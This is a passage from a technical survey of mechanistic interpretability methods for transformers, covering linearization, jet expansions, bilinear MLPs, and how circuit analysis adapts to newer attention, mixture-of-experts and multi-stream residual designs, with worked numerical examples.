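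A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's output for the wrong reason. If "in" followed "keep" in all its training text, a feature that detected only "keep" would match the neuron in the earlier table on that text but fail on "keep … at". Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that methods which depend on a dataset may work poorly outside it. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) argues that transcoders bypass the MLP layers rather than explain them. Analyses that freeze attention patterns also need a separate method to explain those patterns.

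### An exact linear map for one prompt

Freezing can also be extended to the MLP layer's own neurons. Many activation functions multiply their input by a gate, a number that depends on that input. Swish, for example, is x · sigmoid(x). Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, treats such nonlinear factors as constants, along with the attention patterns and normalization scales. At x = 2, the gate is 0.88, and freezing it gives the linear function 0.88x:

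| Input | Swish | Function frozen at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

An ordinary derivative wouldn't reproduce the output even at 2. The slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18.

For models without biases, the final vector then becomes a sum with one matrix per input token:

```
y = Σ_i J_i x_i
```

Golden computed these matrices for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The error's standard deviation was about a millionth of the output's with 32-bit numbers and a thousandth with 16-bit numbers. The matrices had very low rank. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and possible next words. The directions from early layers, however, were unintelligible.

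An exact match on one prompt is weaker evidence than it seems, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y x^T / |x|² maps x to y exactly, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Golden's matrices do come from the model's weights, but they depend on a choice of what to freeze. For example, if a neuron multiplies two inputs with values 2 and 3, freezing the first gives 2 times the second input, which credits the whole output of 6 to the second. Freezing the second instead credits the whole output to the first, and both versions are exact.

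The matrices also must be recomputed for every prompt. Golden notes that even a small change to the input alters them greatly, but considers this less important because prompts consist of separate tokens. Yet replacing a token usually changes the input much more, so the matrices can't be used to predict what the model would do with a different word.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the error of a linear description based on ordinary derivatives when no input coordinate changes by more than ε. The error is at most ε times the largest total change in the slopes within that range. For f(x) = x² around x = 1, with ε = 0.1, the slope changes by at most 0.2, so the bound is 0.02. The largest actual error is 0.01.

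Finding the largest change is intractable for a transformer, so the study estimated it from samples and added a 50% safety margin. In a four-layer synthetic transformer, a bound guaranteed to hold was at least 75 times as large as this estimate. That bound is probably too loose to be useful, but the estimate could be too low because the samples may miss the worst case.

A linearized MLP layer does allow path expansion to continue. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) writes a layer with linearized attention A and a linearized MLP M as

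```
(I + M)(I + A) v = v + Av + Mv + MAv
```

For a given input, the four terms describe how small changes pass through the layer around both attention and the MLP, through attention only, through the MLP only, or through both. Averaging such derivatives over many prompts, as the Jacobian lens does, gives a general map that is no longer exact for any one prompt.

### Jet expansions

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for splitting a nonlinear layer's output between its inputs, with a remainder. A jet is a Taylor series cut off after a chosen order, treated as a function. To split f(x_1 + x_2), the method expands f around each input and takes a weighted average of the expansions, with weights that sum to one.

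For f(z) = z² with inputs 1 and 2 and equal weights, the true output is 9:

| Order | Expansion around 1 | Expansion around 2 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 | 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The first-order terms are closer, but each now depends on both inputs because its expansion is evaluated at their total, 3. A second-order expansion would be exact for this function, but for a transformer there may be a remainder at every order. Applying the method to all L attention and MLP layers gives 2^L paths. The logit lens is the special case that expands the final step to order 0 around an intermediate vector.

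Chen and colleagues describe the expansions as ways to rewrite a model rather than approximations of it. In tests on 100 sentences with several GPT models, the expansions' logits had an average cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own, though this varied with the model and the expansion's order. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the logits, so it isn't a full measure of error. The weights can be optimized for each input, which improves the match but makes the expansion specific to that input.

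The main advantage is that short paths can be evaluated for the whole vocabulary without any text. In OLMo-7B, the path through one early MLP layer promoted the ending "-ing". Removing components identified this way always lowered the relevant logits, but the drops for four attention heads ranged from 0.157 to 0.0001, and the smallest provide little confirmation.

The researchers also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, trained to avoid toxic output. The probability that short paths gave to toxic word pairs was only 2% lower in the chat version. They conclude that the chat version still contains the toxic knowledge. However, the chat training may have acted mainly through attention, which these paths leave out.

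### Bilinear MLPs

It is also possible to change the architecture so that its weights can be analyzed exactly. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other activation function:

```
MLP(x) = P ( (W x) ⊙ (V x) )
```

It is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function on the gate. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. For any output direction u, the layer's output is a sum over pairs of input coordinates, which a symmetric matrix Q describes completely. As Pearce and colleagues show, the eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of Q give

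```
u · MLP(x) = x^T Q x = Σ_i λ_i ( v_i · x )²
```

This holds for every input, with no frozen values, and the eigenvectors don't interact. If Q multiplies two inputs a and b, the sum has two terms:

```
a b = (a + b)² / 4  −  (a − b)² / 4
```

When only one input is present, the terms cancel. When both are 1, the result is 1, so the layer detects the combination.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature promotes words like "good" after a negation such as "not" in a context that would otherwise suggest words like "bad". Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A negative sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with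 the feature's activation when it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

They also tested features more broadly, in this model and two larger ones with 12 and 16 layers. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, so a decomposition short enough for a person to read is only approximate, although the full one is exact.

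A bilinear model learned a hidden rule for labeling handwritten digits, based on whether they resembled a particular "1" or its negative. The model's weights had one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. Earlier attempts to find the rule in a different architecture had required the dataset and a hint. However, the task suits the method unusually well because a squared dot product is large for both an image and its negative.

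Bilinear layers reached the same loss as gated layers with an activation function when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. The greater limitation is that the method doesn't apply to existing models with other activation functions. In deep models, it also needs meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders. The analysis therefore still depends partly on a dataset, as transcoders do. Like singular vectors, the eigenvectors may mix features that aren't orthogonal.

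Path expansion can continue through a bilinear layer, but some terms then involve pairs of paths. If the input is the sum p + q, the output contains a term for p, a term for q and an interaction, 2 p^T Q q. The 13 paths into the first MLP layer of a model like GPT-2 small would give 13 single terms and 78 interactions. A second bilinear layer would multiply these terms in pairs again. With attention patterns and normalization scales frozen, the logits of a 12-layer model would be a polynomial of degree 4,096 in the embeddings. The exact expansion therefore quickly becomes too large to use as layers are added.

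## Circuit analysis of current transformer designs

Most recent open-weight models differ from GPT-2 in their attention layers, MLP layers or residual stream. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts attention designs across 138 entries in his gallery of language models. Only four entries, including GPT-2 XL, use classic attention with separate matrices for every head. Grouped-query attention and its relatives appear in 96, latent attention in 36, and a mix of sliding-window and global layers in 46. The categories overlap, and closely related models count separately.

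*K2-Horizon* (2026), *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) are technical reports on three such model families. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives the layer counts of a fourth model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Attention | MLP layers | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | separate matrices for each head | dense | plain sum |
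| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | grouped-query, gated | mixture of experts | plain sum |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | three recurrent layers, then one sparse layer | mixture of experts | four branches, gated reads |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | compressed, one key-value entry for all heads | mixture of experts | four streams, learned mixing |
| Kimi K3 | 69 recurrent layers, 24 gated latent layers | mixture of experts | attention over earlier layers |

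### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, the heads in a group have their own W_Q and W_O but share W_K and W_V. This saves memory, because the model stores one key and one value per group for each earlier token. For a group of four heads,

```
W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K        W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V        h = 1, 2, 3, 4
```

When four attention heads of width 64 share key and value projections, each head still has ordinary QK and OV circuits, so path expansion stays exact. But together the heads read source tokens through only 64 key dimensions and 64 value dimensions, whereas four heads with separate projections could use up to 256 of each.

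Suppose the shared keys have two entries, (1, 0) at "Mary", (0, 1) at "John" and (0, 0) at "store". The four heads can still attend differently:

| Head | Query | "Mary" | "John" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4 | (−4, −4) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

None of the four heads in the group can respond to a property that leaves both key entries unchanged. Composition has the same limit, since no head in the group can use an earlier head's output in its keys if W_K times that earlier head's W_O is zero. Patching one key also changes all four heads' attention patterns, so an experiment on a single head has to intervene on its scores or its query instead.

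Circuit methods already work on models with grouped-query attention, which the Llama 3 models use. For example, the contrastive-covariance experiments with lists and labelled boxes used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct.

Multi-head latent attention compresses each source token into one short vector, from which every head in the layer computes its key and value:

```
c_j    = W_D x_j
W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_UK^h W_D        W_OV^h = W_O^h W_UV^h W_D
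```

In Kimi K3, this vector has 512 entries. The circuits are again products of fixed matrices, apart from any normalization of c. If W_D times an earlier head's W_O is zero, that head has no K- or V-composition with any head in the layer, so computing this one product can rule out many connections.

DeepSeek-V4 uses a single vector as both key and value for all heads, so W_K and W_V are the same matrix, W_KV. It also merges the vectors of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, with a separate weight for each token and channel. If s_j holds the weights for token j, the path from that token contains W_O diag(s_j) W_KV. The model computes s_j from the tokens' content, so a researcher must freeze it along with the attention pattern. The OV matrix then differs between source tokens.

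### Normalized queries and keys

Some models normalize queries and keys before taking their dot product, which stops attention scores from growing too large in training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives training stability as the reason. Apart from constants and learned scales, which fold into W_QK, the score becomes

```
score = x_i^T W_QK x_j / ( |q_i| |k_j| )
```

When queries and keys are scaled to length 1, the attention score is no longer bilinear in the residual vectors, because the lengths being divided out depend on those vectors. Scaling can also change which key scores highest. For example, the query (1, 0) has a raw score of 3 with the key (3, 0) and 4 with the key (4, 4). After scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.71, so the first key now has the higher score.

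Freezing the two lengths makes the score a sum over pairs of features again, but it can hide a head's effect on the score. Suppose an earlier head supplied the (0, 4) in the second key. That part is orthogonal to the query, so with a frozen length it contributes nothing to the score. But if the length is recomputed, removing that part leaves (4, 0) and raises the score from 0.71 to 1. An error in a key's length can therefore change which token gets the highest score. An error in the query's length can't, because it changes all of a destination's scores by the same factor.

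### Output gates

An output gate multiplies a head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes at the destination token:

```
h_i = Σ_j A[i,j] W_O diag(g_i) W_V x_j        g_i = sigmoid( W_G x_i )
```

The OV circuit W_O diag(g_i) W_V now depends on the destination. (K2-Horizon uses softplus instead of a sigmoid, so its gate can exceed 1.) This removes a limitation of the one-layer model, in which a head that supports "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay". Let one channel of the head promote "mind" by 5 and another promote "bay" by 4, with attention weights on "keep" of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at". If the gate is (0.95, 0.05) at "in" and (0.05, 0.95) at "at", the changes to the logits are

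| Present token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 3.80 | 0.16 |
| "at" | 0.15 | 2.28 |

A gate with only one number per head can't do this, because it scales both entries in a row equally.

Freezing the gate g_i makes the head linear again but doesn't explain what sets the gate's values, just as freezing the attention pattern doesn't explain the pattern. Earlier heads can affect the gate through its weights W_G, so there is a fourth kind of composition to check besides Q-, K- and V-composition.

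Gates also let a head write nothing without attending to an attention sink, and the A.X K2 report lists weaker sinks among their benefits. DeepSeek-V4 instead adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. This doesn't affect path expansion, which doesn't require the weights to sum to one.

### Windows, selected tokens and recurrent layers

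A sliding window sets A[i,j] to zero beyond a fixed distance, which rules out many paths. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters in which 39 of 48 layers have a window of 128 tokens. An induction head in one of those layers can't copy a token from 200 places back. Three such layers in a row can carry information over at most 3 × 127 = 381 tokens, so any longer path must use a global layer.

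In other models, a small extra network called an indexer chooses the tokens. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the indexer in Kimi K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. A head may then ignore a token because the head gives it a low score or because the indexer left it out, and the QK circuit covers only the first reason. Gradients don't reveal the second, because small changes don't affect the selection unless they move a token across the cutoff between ranks 2,048 and 2,049.

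Qwen's developers replaced full attention with this kind of selection late in training, and the loss differed from that of full attention by only about 0.0001. The omitted paths may still have been useful before the switch, since switching a smaller model to sparse attention clearly reduced performance until the rest of the model had trained with it for a while.

The recurrent layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3 have no attention pattern, but one can derive an equivalent. Qwen's version, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a matrix S that it updates at every token:

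```
S_t = P_t S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_t^T        P_t = α_t ( I − β_t k_t k_t^T )        y_t = S_t^T q_t
```

Here α sets how much of the old matrix survives, and β sets how strongly the layer writes the new value. Substituting each step into the next gives

```
y_t = Σ_{j ≤ t} a[t,j] v_j        a[t,j] = β_j q_t^T P_t P_{t−1} … P_{j+1} k_j
```

The output is therefore a weighted sum of values, as in attention, but the weights can be negative and depend on the tokens in between. If α and β are 1 and the next token has the same unit-length key, the earlier token's weight becomes zero because the new value replaces the old one. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention lets each channel decay at its own rate. This changes P but not the form of the sum.

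The layer also passes queries, keys and values through a short convolution, which mixes each token's vectors with those of the few tokens before it, and then through a nonlinear function. To treat the values as linear in the residual stream, a researcher must freeze that function too. The convolution can add information about the previous token to a token's key, as a previous-token head does in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models could learn from context once their keys contained this information. An induction mechanism in a model with this convolution may therefore have no previous-token head that researchers could find with composition scores.

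### Gated MLPs and mixtures of experts

In K2-Horizon, as in many current models, each MLP neuron reads the residual stream twice:

```
neuron = swish( w_gate · x ) × ( w_up · x )
```

An earlier component thus has two virtual weights to each neuron, one for the gate and one for the quantity the gate multiplies. If the gate's input is 2, the gate's value is 1.76, and the neuron outputs 5.28 when the other factor is 3 and −5.28 when it is −3. The neuron can therefore promote a set of tokens in one context and suppress them in another, so we can't tell which it does from its output weights alone.

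A mixture-of-experts layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token:

```
MLP(x) = Σ_{e in chosen set} p_e(x) MLP_e(x)
```

Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts. Freezing the chosen set and the weights p_e is like freezing an attention pattern, since both show where information went without explaining why. The experts remain nonlinear, so continuing path expansion through them requires frozen gates or a transcoder.

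The router's choice can also change abruptly. Suppose it picks one expert and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.9. Removing an attention head that added 0.2 to the first score switches the token to a different MLP, and an analysis that holds the router's choice fixed would miss this. DeepSeek-V4 avoids this problem in its first several layers, which choose experts using a fixed function of the token's ID, so changes to the residual stream can't affect the choice.

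A large virtual weight from an expert in one layer to an expert in the next has no direct effect at a position unless the routers select both experts there, so analyzing these weights also requires checking which experts are selected at the same positions.

### Parallel and repeated layers

In a parallel layer, the attention heads and the MLP read the same vector:

```
x_new = x + Σ_h h( LN(x) ) + MLP( LN(x) )
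```

In a parallel layer, no path runs from the heads to the MLP. This leaves three routes through each layer instead of four, so 12 parallel layers have 3^12, or 531,441, paths, compared with about 16.8 million in GPT-2 small. A neuron that detects "keep … in" would have to be in a later layer than the head that brings in "keep".

Repeating layers adds virtual weights from later layers to earlier ones, and from a component to itself. Raschka lists one such model, GLM-5.4, which runs layers 27 to 54 twice. A head in layer 50 can then write something that layer 30 reads on the second pass.

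### Two streams in place of one

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the residual vector with several parallel streams. A layer reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output back to each of them with a different weight, while a small matrix mixes the old contents. With two streams and layer output c,

```
layer reads:    r1 x1 + r2 x2
stream 1:       x1  →  B11 x1 + B12 x2 + w1 c
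stream 2:       x2  →  B21 x1 + B22 x2 + w2 c
```

Multiplying many unrestricted mixing matrices together can make the signal grow out of control. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) therefore constrains the mixing matrix B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one.

Consider a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. Both streams start as the embedding, and the model combines them with weights r_out before the unembedding. Let r_l be the row of read weights for layer l, w_l its column of write weights, B_l its mixing matrix and **1** the column (1, 1). With everything frozen, and these weights the same at every token, the logits are

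```
T =  ( r_out B_2 B_1 1 )              Id ⊗ W_U W_E
  +  ( r_out B_2 w_1 )( r_1 1 )       A^1 ⊗ W_U W_OV^1 W_E
  +  ( r_out w_2 )( r_2 B_1 1 )       A^2 ⊗ W_U W_OV^2 W_E
  +  ( r_out w_2 )( r_2 w_1 )( r_1 1 )   A^2 A^1 ⊗ W_U W_OV^2 W_OV^1 W_E
```

These are the four paths of the ordinary model, each multiplied by a number. Virtual weights change in the same way. From layer u to a later layer v, they are

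```
( r_v B_{v−1} … B_{u+1} w_u )  W_I W_O
```

If layer 1 writes only to stream 1 and layer 3 reads only from stream 2, the number in brackets is zero, however large W_I W_O is, unless layer 2 mixes the streams. With a mixing matrix of 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, the number is 0.1, or 0.9 if layer 3 reads from stream 1 instead.

In DeepSeek-V4, the model computes r, w and B separately for each token. The weights therefore show which connections are possible, but measuring their strength on a given prompt requires running the model. The logit lens is also harder to apply, because there is no longer a single vector to project. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume one residual stream, and it adapts activation patching and ablation to models with several.

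### What trained models do with their streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention or MLP layer spread its reading and writing over only about two streams. Most tokens in a text shared the same dominant stream at a given layer, but the dominant stream changed with depth. The researchers then altered the connections without retraining:

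| Change | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest write weights per token | 11.46 | 2.7% |
| Only the two largest write weights per token | 12.72 | 14.0% |

This makes circuit analysis easier than it looks from the equations. One can probably treat B as a fixed matrix in the first half of this model and as the identity in the second, although Zhao and colleagues tested the two simplifications separately. The read and write weights are harder to simplify. Keeping only the two largest write weights cut accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 95.75% to 58.15%, a much larger drop than one would expect from the rise in perplexity.

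Smaller models may come closer to having a single stream. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied models with 120 and 360 million parameters and found that mixing often stayed near the identity and that interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream. The difference from DeepSeek-V4-Flash could come from size, training or the constraint on B.

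Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches but no mixing matrix. Each branch is a plain sum of past outputs, so the model's developers could split every layer's input exactly into contributions from earlier layers. The read weights differ for each channel, so a diagonal matrix between W_I and W_O replaces the scalar in front of W_I W_O, and the model is no longer invariant under rotations of the stream.

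They compared a 20-layer model of this design with an otherwise identical model with one stream. One of the four branches mostly preserved early outputs over long distances, and the other three served nearby layers. For example, the first recurrent layer's share of the input to the attention layer at depth 15 was 2.0% in the one-stream model and 13.8% in the four-branch model. All five models they checked had exactly one such long-range branch. The shares measure the lengths of vectors, so a large share doesn't prove that the later layer uses the information. Neither this analysis nor the one by Zhao and colleagues traces a circuit for a particular task.

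The Qwen developers also tried letting each layer read only the two branches with the highest gate values. Pre-training loss and benchmark scores hardly changed, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. A path that seems unnecessary in the base model may therefore matter after post-training.

### Attention over earlier layers

Kimi (2026) names attention residuals as one of the two designs on which Kimi K3 is built. Instead of reading a plain sum, each layer computes a weighted average of earlier outputs. In the full version, which *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, layer l has a learned query q_l and reads

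```
input to layer l = Σ_{i<l} α_{l,i} c_i        α_{l,i} = softmax over i of ( q_l · RMSNorm(c_i) )
```

where c_0 is the embedding and c_i is the output of layer i. The virtual weights from layer i to layer l become α_{l,i} W_I W_O. Freezing the weights α at each token makes the reads linear, and a component's direct logit attribution gains a similar factor if the unembedding also reads such an average.

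The softmax weights on earlier layers' outputs sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. If two outputs have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a change to the second output raises its score to 2, both weights become 0.5, and the first output loses influence even though it hasn't changed. An ablation can therefore strengthen every other path into a layer, which is a possible new source of self-repair.

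Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so Kimi K3 sums outputs within eight groups of layers and attends over the group totals. Each layer attends over at most nine sources: the embedding, up to seven finished groups and the running total of its own group. All outputs in a finished group share one weight, so their virtual weights keep the same proportions as in a plain sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar scheme with groups of eight layers, counting attention and mixture-of-experts layers separately.

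*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that a layer in an ordinary transformer can't select one earlier layer's output from the sum. It can only read directions, so some component has to erase any unwanted output in those directions. With attention over layers, a later layer can give the unwanted output a weight near zero while another layer still reads it at full strength. In the grouped version, a layer can only weight whole groups, so components within a group may still need to erase one another's outputs.
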